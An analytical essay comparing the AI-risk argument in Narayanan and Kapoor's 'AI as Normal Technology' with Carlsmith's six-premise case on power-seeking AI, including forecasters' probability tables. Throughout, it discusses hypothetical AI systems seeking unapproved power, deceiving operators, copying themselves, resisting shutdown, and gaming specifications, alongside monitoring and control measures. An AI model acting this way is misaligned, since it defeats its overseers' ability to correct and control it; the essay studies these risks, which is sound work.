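# The AI risk argument as "AI as Normal Technology" states it, compared with its proponents' own premises

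## The two-step argument the essay attributes to its opponents

Many researchers believe that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which could cause a global catastrophe or even human extinction. Their argument usually concerns superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities in nearly every field. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith have each made the argument at length, as have Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In another version, people gradually lose their influence as AI takes over their work, without any AI seizing power. These accounts reach similar conclusions from different premises.

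"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reduces the AI risk argument to two causal steps. Growing capability gives AI systems power, and powerful systems escape human control. This summary takes up only a few sentences and one diagram in an essay of some 15,000 words, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor use it to locate their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence. They think society can block the first step, and that their opponents have more or less given up on blocking it.

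### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal"

Narayanan is a professor of computer science. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy when the essay came out in 2025. They had already written a book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), about dubious and harmful uses of AI. *At a glance*, the index of their own writing, lists the essay first among the texts that set out their general framework. They are now expanding the essay into a second book.

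The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor or dull, though the word has misled a fair number of readers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and said that he and Kapoor are not AI skeptics. In an interview the same year, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he called existential threats to humanity a valid worry but insisted that the big changes will take decades.

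By calling AI "normal," Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that it is something like a separate species, an autonomous entity that helps shape its own future. They treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe present AI, predict the foreseeable future, and recommend a way of treating the technology. Part of their reply to the risk argument is therefore advice about how to keep its conclusion from coming true, which does not show that the argument is false.

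"AI as Normal Technology" relies on a theory of how inventions reach the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the building of products with those methods, adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product), and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in factory productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, according to the essay, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old now, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. If benefit and harm both come from deployment, people have time to act after a laboratory builds a capability and before it affects the outside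 world.

### Capability and power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor restate their opponents' case because they think its usual vocabulary weakens it. Writers on superintelligence often rank species by intelligence along a line, with future AI far beyond humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a good definition of intelligence that works across species, let alone a one-dimensional scale. They also think the property that matters for everyone else is power, not intelligence, and they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment".

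Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is human history. Knowledge, tools and technology let people today alter the planet's climate, though they differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with humans before technology, and future humans who work with AI will be even more powerful.

"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't formally define capability, but it uses the word in close to its ordinary sense, to mean the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. It describes progress as a ladder of generality. Each rung lets a computer do more tasks with less programming effort, as machine learning did when it replaced hand-written rules with training examples.

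Capability is worth separating from power because what a system can do to the world depends heavily on what somebody has connected it to. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, plays better than any person but can change only the position on a board. Automated trading programs far less general than a modern chatbot probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. An argument that runs straight from "very intelligent" to "very dangerous" leaves out how the system would gain power, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask for that step.

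"AI as Normal Technology" defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment," which doesn't settle whose power increases when a machine improves. Its history of technology treats better tools as increasing humanity's power, while its account of the fear about AI treats better AI as increasing the power of AI systems. Presumably the answer depends on who directs the machine. If so, saying that an AI system "has power" already assumes some of the loss of control that is supposed to come later in the argument.

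### The diagram and its two arrows

The essay's diagram shows a causal chain in which increasing AI capability gives AI systems more and more power, which leads to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it makes no difference whether the capabilities are humanlike or superhuman. They agree in passing with their opponents that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will keep growing, which is a bigger concession than the essay's title suggests. They do not rely on the common objection that AI will soon stop improving. Because they grant this growth, they see only two places to prevent a loss of control, one at each step of the argument.

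At the second arrow stands alignment, the effort to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Misalignment in the essay means that a system acts against the intent of its developer or user even though no user wishes harm and nothing has malfunctioned. The fault lies in the design or the command, because it is hard to specify an objective completely and correctly. (Other writers use "alignment" for agreement with human values in general, and Narayanan and Kapoor set that usage aside.)

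Narayanan and Kapoor describe the superintelligence view as pessimistic about the first arrow. They say its adherents doubt that anyone can stop an arbitrarily capable system from gaining dangerous power, and so work on alignment in the hope that an arbitrarily powerful system will not turn against people. They call their own view "precisely the opposite." The passage names nobody who holds the superintelligence view.

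The essay offers plenty of support for the optimistic half of "the opposite". Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They think few real tasks resemble chess, where speed of calculation lets a machine far outperform people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They also list ways to keep a capable system within bounds. An auditor can assess it before deployment, a monitor can watch for unexpected behaviour, a circuit breaker can halt it at a set threshold, and the security principle of least privilege limits its access to what its task requires.

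The pessimistic half of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, their doubt about alignment, has a narrower basis. It comes mostly from misuse, where the user *does* wish harm. Suppose a criminal asks a language model for a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the email will serve a marketing campaign or a fraud, because only the criminal's own software links it to the stolen passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no amount of training will make a model refuse every harmful request, and that the main defences must sit outside the model, in email filters, access limits and hardened infrastructure. This is convincing about misuse, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a system would turn against honest users, which is the subject of the second arrow.

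Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to abandon alignment either. In "AI as Normal Technology", they say it has reduced harmful outputs and made commercial deployment possible. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organization called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favoured a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment. They identified resilience, the capacity to absorb harm, as the most neglected part. "Precisely the opposite" is therefore slightly overstated, though it does describe where each side would put most of its effort.

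### The argument written out

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to their opponents looks like this:

1. AI capabilities will go on increasing indefinitely.
2. If they do, AI systems will acquire enough power to pose a catastrophic risk.
3. If AI systems have that much power, people will lose control of them unless alignment succeeds.
4. Alignment will not succeed.
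5. Therefore people will lose control of AI systems.

The second line is the first step, and the third line is the second step. The restated case calls these steps "the two pillars", but Narayanan and Kapoor call them "causal steps" and don't use the word "pillar" in the essay or in their guide to it. The fourth line is not in the diagram and has to be added for the conclusion to follow.

The wording above is also stronger than the essay's, which says that rising capability "may" lead to more power. If every step is qualified with "may", the argument shows only that people might lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that conclusion. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Proponents who want policy to change usually need a stronger claim, and several of them offer probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor reject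 such numbers on the grounds that AI catastrophe has no reference class of similar past events, like the one insurers have for car accidents, and no precise model, like the one that exists for poker.

Even in the stronger wording, the argument leans on several things that the diagram leaves unsaid.

- Something has to convert capability into power. Being able to run a company is not the same as having one, and the arrow gives no mechanism.
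- The power has to belong to the AI system. If its operators direct everything it does, then they are the powerful ones, and the worry becomes one about people.
- A powerful system has to be disposed to act against human interests. The diagram has no place for a system's goals, which is odd, given how much of the literature is about goals.
- People have to fail to notice and correct the problem in time. Between the first sign of trouble and a final loss of control there could be years of repairs.
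- Losing control has to be catastrophic. The chain stops at the loss itself, and extinction or permanent subjection would be a further step.

"Loss of control" also needs a definition. Judging by the safeguards in the essay, control means that people can oversee a system, stop it and reverse what it has done. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an extreme arrangement that usually decays into rubber-stamping. Losing control would then mean losing those abilities, whether over one program in one company for an afternoon or over most of the world's machines for good. The diagram uses the same words for both cases, though only something near the second deserves the fear.

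A government that wanted to prevent a loss of control could try to stop capabilities from growing. Narayanan and Kapoor treat growth as a given, so the diagram leaves out this option, but people who advocate a halt would say that growth is a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to answering them in the essay's policy section, where they argue against nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many actors can get powerful AI. They think it is unenforceable, because the know-how is already widespread and training costs keep falling, and harmful, because it would leave society dependent on a handful of companies and models.

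### Power taken and power handed over

The phrase "acquiring power" covers two very different things. An AI system can take power, for instance by breaking into other computers or deceiving the people who run it, or people can grant it power by giving it a budget, the password to a database, or the authority to approve loans.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss both AI that takes power and AI that is given it. Their examples of the first are an agent that "escapes" and copies itself, and the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that seizes the world's resources for a trivial goal. They also consider an agent that controls almost every consumer device and wipes out data on a catastrophic scale. Such an agent would have that control because customers installed it. They warn, too, that some safety measures would give AI more power. If developers let a model make safety decisions on its own, and give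 it wide access to sensitive data so that it can make them well, they increase the autonomy and reach that they were afraid of.

The first step could mean that people hand power to AI systems or that the systems take it, and different things stand in the way of each. Slow adoption limits how much power people hand over, since a hospital that needs ten years to trust a diagnostic system gives it very little in the meantime. It does hardly anything to stop a system from taking power. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) concede a similar point about human criminals in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they note that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything. They separate their economic argument, which rests on the speed of diffusion, from their argument about misuse, which rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given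 capability. They were not writing about AI systems that act on their own, but it is hard to see why the point wouldn't apply to those too. The useful protections against a system taking power are downstream defences, meaning protections outside the AI model such as access limits, monitoring and hardened infrastructure.

The role of alignment also changes if a system takes power instead of being given it. When people give a system power, the diagram has the right order, since the system becomes powerful first and everything then depends on whether it behaves. But a system that *takes* power must already be inclined to take it, so its misalignment matters in the first step, before it has much power. Successful alignment would be one way to block that step, and someone who works on alignment for this reason has not given up on the first arrow. This is the most serious doubt about the restatement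 so far, and whether it applies depends on what the proponents claim about where AI systems would get their power.

### The restatement of September 2025

Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarized their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long causal chain runs from an increase in capability to an effect on society. Benefits and risks arrive when someone deploys AI, so individuals, organizations and governments get many chances to shape them, and the speed of capability development matters less than people suppose. Repeating their concession about capability, they told readers who were warming to the essay out of disappointment with GPT-5 that this was a misunderstanding, because neither a weak release nor a breakthrough tomorrow would be evidence for or against their view.

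Two additions bear on the risk argument. The first is that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". A system can't get past a licensing rule, a locked laboratory or a bank's approval procedure by improving its own technical design, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that makes the next AI systems better) as a crux. This makes the reply to the first step clearer than it was in the essay. But the words "and should be" add a demand on governments and companies to the factual claim that such limits exist. Governments and companies might not meet that demand, and a proponent of the risk argument can agree with it while expecting people to remove the limits for convenience or profit.

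The other addition is that control without alignment is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Control belongs at both arrows of the diagram. Denying a system access to money or laboratories keeps it from gaining power, which is the first arrow. Watching a system that already has power, and shutting it down when it misbehaves, belongs at the second, where the essay had placed only alignment. So the guide contains a reply to both steps, while the essay presented its disagreement as one about the first.

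The guide also separates the economic case from the safety case. Narayanan and Kapoor think the two rest on largely different arguments, and that a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. The few premises they share include the claim that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Evidence that AI spreads slowly through offices therefore doesn't establish that people can control it. Narayanan has been somewhat cautious about the safety case. In his slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, he answers the question of how prepared society is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." In the 2026 keynote, he defended the framework as correct unless and until some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement.

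### Four verdicts on a premise

If the two steps leave out one of the proponents' premises, Narayanan and Kapoor may still have considered it. They say in the essay that they are stating a worldview, not defending a proposition, and that a point-by-point response to the literature would have made the essay several times longer. When Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published a long reply, they declined in the guide to answer it point by point because they and he disagree even about what the disagreement is. Still, they use the two steps to say where their opponents' pessimism lies and what their opponents rely on, so it is fair to ask whether the opponents would recognize the description as their own view.

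For any premise in the fuller versions of the argument, four verdicts are possible.

A premise is *granted* here if Narayanan and Kapoor accept it. They clearly grant that AI capability will grow indefinitely, so a proponent who spends a chapter proving that AI will keep improving has proved something Narayanan and Kapoor already believe.

"AI as Normal Technology" has *targeted* a premise when it argues against that premise. For example, its whole discussion of audits, access limits and staged adoption opposes the claim that nobody will be able to keep a sufficiently capable AI system from gaining dangerous power. Readers can also judge the quality of this reply, and have to ask whether the essay is calling the premise false or only avoidable.

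A premise is *merged* when Narayanan and Kapoor combine it with others into one step. For example, their diagram has one arrow for both the claim that some AI systems will try to gain power and the claim that these attempts will succeed. A person could easily believe the first and deny the second, thinking that a clumsy attempt would alert everyone. The diagram doesn't show which claim Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, so a reader has to look for the answer in what they write about deception and downstream defences.

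A premise is *omitted* when it has no place in the two steps. One example is the claim that companies will neglect safety because their competitors do, since neither step involves competition. The diagram omits this premise, but the essay answers it in a section on arms races. Narayanan and Kapoor point out there that American steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms once competed by cutting back on safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. They add that among self-driving car companies the careful one, Waymo, has done best. One can dispute how far those industries resemble AI.

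The result is different if the premise is about armies instead of companies, and holds that armed forces will give AI systems authority over weapons because their rivals are doing so. Neither the two steps nor the rest of the essay states or answers that premise. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and its own dynamics, which would need deeper study.

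## Carlsmith's six premises and where the two steps fall

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the case for AI catastrophe as six numbered premises and assigned a probability to each. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI safety, and presented the case as one version of a "core argument" behind the concern. Carlsmith separates claims that Narayanan and Kapoor combine in their two steps, which makes the two versions unusually easy to compare.

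All six premises carry a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith chose a date within the lifetime of many readers, or of their children, so that they would remember they may see how it turns out. Each premise also assumes that the earlier ones are true. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. People will be able to build APS systems, and to afford them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
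3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, will be much harder to build than APS systems that do seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together they will cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
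6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

"APS" stands for three properties. *Advanced capability* means that a system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. *Agentic planning* means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that the model is accurate enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answer in its plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans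 in this sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board.

The trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 is high, but well short of an existential catastrophe. For comparison, Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and cites an estimate of $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. The threshold applies to the combined damage from all the systems, so many moderate incidents could add up to it. He defines an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization, which would include extinction or permanent subjection.

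### A verdict on each premise

In the table, the essay's first step goes from capability to power, and its second goes from power to loss of control. The short names are those Carlsmith later gave his premises.

| Premise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | Mostly granted | Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep growing. Part of their first step is already inside Carlsmith's definition of capability. |
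| 2. Incentives | Omitted | Neither step explains why anyone would build or deploy these systems. The essay discusses market incentives elsewhere. |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Merged | The second step combines the difficulty of alignment with everything that follows if it fails. |
| 4. High-impact failures | Merged | The first step has one arrow for trying to gain power and for succeeding. |
| 5. Disempowerment | Targeted | The essay's main reply is that people can keep capable systems from gaining catastrophic power. |
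| 6. Catastrophe | Omitted | The diagram stops at the loss of control. |

The verdict on premise 3, which concerns the difficulty of alignment, is the least certain of the six. The premise compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building an unsafe one that somebody would still want to use. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second part, since they expect an unsafe system to fail its early tests before anybody trusts it with much. Their doubt that alignment can serve as the main defence seems to support the premise, but a person could think alignment extremely hard and still reject premise 3 because of those early tests.

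### Power inside the definition of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power and ask how a system would get from one to the other. Carlsmith's first premise contains part of the answer, because he counts a system as advanced only if it excels at tasks that bring power. This excludes a system that excels only at chess. An APS system has therefore, by definition, covered part of the essay's first step, from capability to power. It hasn't completed that step, because an AI that can hack better than any person gains no power from that skill until it uses it, and Carlsmith himself warns that getting power is much harder than seeking it.

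Narayanan and Kapoor also define power differently from Carlsmith. They define it as the ability to modify one's environment, while he defines it roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money, computing power or allies. His definition makes it easy to see why a planner would seek power, since having more of these things could help it achieve almost any objective. The essay's definition doesn't include this motive, so a reader who took the diagram as a summary of Carlsmith's argument would miss his reason for expecting trouble.

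Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that capability will increase indefinitely and still deny premise 1, by arguing that AI will expand the range of tasks it can do more than it improves at each one. A machine could climb their ladder of generality forever without beating people at tasks where chance limits how well anyone can do. Narayanan and Kapoor count geopolitical forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interest among these tasks, and think trained humans already do both about as well as anything could.

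This position is consistent, but it doesn't refute premise 1, which requires AI to outperform the best humans only on *some* set of tasks that bring power. An AI could be mediocre at predicting elections and still meet that requirement through scientific research, engineering or hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue that chance limits those tasks in the same way, and it would be odd to argue this about hacking, since a program either has a flaw or doesn't. They do predict that AI will "blow past" human performance in relatively few real-world tasks, but premise 1 needs only a few, and outperforming the best humans requires less than blowing past them.

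The 2070 deadline also gives Narayanan and Kapoor little reason to reject premise 1. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and 2070 is 45 years after their essay appeared, which is longer than electricity took to noticeably raise factory productivity. Besides, premise 1 concerns what people will be able to build, whether or not anyone adopts it, and they accept that AI methods could improve suddenly.

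The diagram doesn't mention the other two properties, planning and strategic awareness. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the subject when they discuss agents that learn by trial and error to maximize a single objective over a long period. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations. But Carlsmith doesn't require a single objective, or a long-term one, and he allows that many systems that don't plan individually could together form one that does. So "mostly granted" seems right, though Narayanan and Kapoor conceded only the point about capability. A critic of premise 1 would do better to dispute the other two properties. Carlsmith says that unclear thinking about agency and planning is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

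### The best humans, or people with AI

Carlsmith compares AI with "the best humans", while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who have AI to help them. This difference matters much more for premise 5, the disempowerment of humanity, than for premise 1, where they appear to disagree outright.

When Carlsmith discusses how AI systems would compete with people for power, he writes that a system could beat the best individual workers by a wide margin and still lose to the best human groups with the best available technology, "including aligned AI technology". So he accepts the essay's comparison, but makes it later in the argument. "The best humans" only marks the level at which he thinks a system becomes worth worrying about. He deliberately set this level low and says it includes some systems that might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. Whether systems at this level could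 disempower everyone depends on their opponents, who would also have AI.

The essay's comparison therefore gives Narayanan and Kapoor a reason to doubt disempowerment, but not a reason to doubt that APS systems are feasible. That reason holds only if the AI helping humans is on their side, which is why Carlsmith specifies *aligned* AI. If the best available systems mostly had the same hidden fault, people who relied on them might be weaker than they thought. An argument against the first step would then depend on some success at the second. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people don't need to trust their most capable systems, because simpler and more reliable AI can oversee those systems, a technique they list. That is a fair answer, but the humans in the comparison would then be getting their help from the weaker AI.

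Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person who plays alongside a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, but they treat chess as an exception. If more kinds of work came to resemble chess, people with AI would be only as strong as the AI, and the comparison would no longer be reassuring. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that AI systems, like humans, could gain the advantages of organizing into groups and inventing technology.

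### Misalignment before power

The biggest mismatch is the order of events. In the essay's diagram, a system becomes powerful and then people lose control of it, with alignment as the last safeguard. In Carlsmith's argument, misaligned power-seeking is how AI systems become powerful. The system's objectives are wrong before anyone deploys it (premise 3), it seeks power because of those objectives (premise 4), and it ends up with more power than humanity only if enough of that power-seeking succeeds (premise 5).

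An AI that manages a company's investments can illustrate the two orders. In the essay's order, the company is pleased with the AI and gives it more and more money, until so much depends on the system that its obedience becomes a serious question. In Carlsmith's order, the system starts with a small account and an objective slightly different from what its designers wanted. It works out that more money and computing power would serve that objective and gets them in ways nobody approved, so people begin to lose control while the account is still small.

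Carlsmith concentrates on systems that seek power because he finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the other kind. An AI that doesn't seek power may do great harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people step in to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably agree, since most of the protections they describe, such as circuit breakers, suit systems that don't resist being switched off.

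Carlsmith considers peaceful routes to power as well as theft and sabotage. He writes that a misaligned system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling people things they want. It would still be gaining power for purposes its designers never intended. From the outside, this would look a lot like the essay's picture, in which customers hand over power willingly, and only the system's reasons would be different.

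Narayanan and Kapoor describe their opponents as having given up hope of blocking the first arrow and turned to alignment instead. That doesn't fit Carlsmith, who treats alignment as a way to block it, since a system with no tendency to seek unintended power gets only the power people decide to give it.

Carlsmith put the chance that power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity, once it had caused a trillion dollars of damage, at 40%. He thought people would more likely than not avoid disempowerment even then, although he also wrote that things would be "looking dire". He gave the same 40% to alignment difficulty, so his numbers don't show that he was more pessimistic about one step than the other.

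Narayanan and Kapoor could defend their sentence by saying that it describes "the superintelligence view", and an APS system doesn't have to be superintelligent. Carlsmith also gives less weight than some writers to scenarios in which a single AI comes to dominate the world, which Bostrom calls unipolar. The sentence may therefore not be about Carlsmith's argument. If it isn't, a reply to the superintelligence view won't automatically answer him.

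### The two premises with no place in the diagram

The incentives premise, unlike most of what the diagram leaves out, is about customers and companies. Carlsmith's example is that if the only tables anyone can make are flammable, demand for tables is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer nonflammable ones. Similarly, companies might build planning agents because agents do the work best, or because the available training methods happen to produce them.

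Carlsmith gave the incentives premise 80%. The remaining 20% came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be that useful, and that collections of specialized systems do most tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine something similar. They point to nuclear reactors, where narrow automated tools handle whatever needs superhuman speed and people control the plant as a whole. They admit that letting AI do larger jobs from end to end "will be an ever-present temptation", but they rely on the safety risks to hold people back. They also predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. The essay therefore answers the incentives premise, although the diagram doesn't show it.

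Carlsmith gave the catastrophe premise a 95% probability. He stopped short of certainty mainly because AI systems that displaced humanity might conceivably create a good future, though he didn't think people should count on it. He added that humans have no deep right to rule over the machines they build, and that sharing power with AI might someday be the right course if people chose it knowingly, but he objected to AI systems forcing it on them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss these points, and don't need to, because they deny that AI will displace humanity.

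Judged by Carlsmith's figures, neither omission is serious. If both premises were certain, his total would rise from about 5% to just under 7%.

### The probabilities

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives the six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is 5.1%, which he rounds to about 5%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried pessimistic and optimistic values for each premise, the result ranged from 1% or less to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In a note of May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying how the six figures had changed.

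Others have assigned their own probabilities to the same premises. The forecasting organization Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in predicting world events) to review the report. They first made forecasts alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and disclosed there that his employer had paid for the project. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, gave his own figures in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

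| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| All six multiplied | about 5% | about 0.2% | about 30% |

The superforecasters' estimates look much like the argument of "AI as Normal Technology" expressed as probabilities. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that APS systems are coming and that alignment will be hard, but they were much more confident that people would contain the results. They gave their answers two years before the essay appeared and may have had different reasons. Their first four figures still imply a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070,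 so someone can think extinction very unlikely and still expect a fair chance of an enormous disaster.

The superforecasters' numbers changed Carlsmith's mind only somewhat. The written arguments in the reviews hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He was least inclined to defer to them on catastrophe, which he considers largely a matter of ethics. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. When asked about a later deadline, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming such AI arrives by 2070.

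Lowering Carlsmith's figure for premise 3, on alignment, reduces his total as much as an equal cut to premise 5, on containment. Suppose someone persuades him that alignment is probably manageable, and he cuts premise 3 from 40% to 5%. The total falls from 5.1% to about 0.6%. It falls to the same level if he leaves premise 3 at 40% but cuts premise 5 from 40% to 5%, because an admirer of Narayanan and Kapoor convinces him that people would almost always stop power-seeking AI before it disempowered them.

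The risk of existential catastrophe is the same in both cases, but the risk of lesser disasters isn't. The chance of a trillion dollars of damage is under 2% with the lower figure for alignment difficulty, but stays at 13.5% with the lower figure for disempowerment, because premise 5 matters only after the damage has occurred. However, the essay's defences of access limits and monitoring should also prevent many of the earlier failures in premise 4, so someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view ought to lower both numbers, as the superforecasters did.

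Narayanan and Kapoor decline to assign probabilities and complain that other people's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The bottom row of the table, which runs from 0.2% to 30%, supports that complaint. But they also say that their essay describes what they consider the *median* outcome. The median outcome could be exactly as they describe even if the chance of catastrophe were 5% or 10%. To contradict Carlsmith's conclusion, they would have to say something about how unlikely the bad cases are, which is hard to do without numbers.

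### Are six premises too many?

People who think the danger is much greater have criticized the format itself. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called that number much too low. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, the catastrophe happens in Carlsmith's model only if all six conditions hold, while in Soares's any one of several conditions could cause it.

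If someone is nearly sure of all six premises and gives each one 90%, multiplying them gives the conclusion only 53%. People dislike giving probabilities much above 90% because it feels overconfident, so a long list of premises can lower the result whatever the subject is. The same habit can raise the estimated risk when the list is of things that must go right for a good outcome. If there are six and each has a 90% chance, the chance of disaster is 47%.

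Lifland also objected that the premises lead readers to ask whether some particular AI system will disempower humanity. He thought the better question was whether the world would reach a state in which *nobody* deploys such a system, which is hard to achieve with many developers. He compared this to a board game, where a good player aims for a position from which winning is likely instead of trying to avoid losing. Carlsmith replied that an inquiry into good outcomes would have to cover far more than his report did, including people's misuse of obedient AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that the state Lifland described was important and that he could have said so more clearly in the report.

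Carlsmith had already faced a similar objection in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where one reader found it strange to be 95% sure that nothing of the kind would happen. He answered that a forecaster who refuses to break a claim into parts can overlook how many things it requires. He also denied that there were many routes around his premises. Practically any catastrophe of this kind would involve high-impact failures, disempowerment and a terrible result, so only the premises about incentives and alignment could easily be false while the conclusion was true. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for instance, with no strong incentive. He didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. (In the report he calls his total a lower bound for this reason.)

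The numbers in the table give the objection a little support. When the superforecasters estimated the overall probability directly, they said 1%, five times what their answers on the separate premises imply. Soares and Lifland would predict a gap in that direction, but multiplying medians is crude and could produce one by itself. Using the same six premises also didn't stop Lifland from reaching 30%. He disagrees with Carlsmith because he put in different figures, chiefly on alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

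Carlsmith's other reply was an appendix that makes the argument with three premises. They are that APS systems become feasible (65%), that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (35%), and that the misaligned ones, once deployed, disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. This match is weak evidence against the bias, since Carlsmith deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove it.

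The appendix is more useful for judging the essay, because it shows which premises Carlsmith was willing to compress. He drops incentives as a separate premise, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. He also combines high-impact failures, disempowerment and the judgment that the result would be catastrophic, which merges attempt and success as their first arrow does. Since he made these changes himself, it would be unfair to hold them against Narayanan and Kapoor. But even with half the premises gone, his argument still has alignment failing before AI systems gain their power.

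Other summaries keep it too. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, divided the argument into preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. A table in the appendix matches these with Carlsmith's premises. It splits the three APS properties into separate preconditions and lists no counterpart to the premise about incentives. The premise about high-impact failures becomes the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, without Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, states the argument in one sentence, in which agents with many different goals seek power and *thereby* disempower humanity.

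Hadshar's table also divides alignment difficulty into specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal isn't quite the one they wanted. In goal misgeneralization, it learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute misalignment to the difficulty of specifying objectives completely and correctly, and their example of a racing program that circled endlessly to collect points is specification gaming. This explanation doesn't cover goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the specification is correct, though they would rely on the same downstream defences against both.

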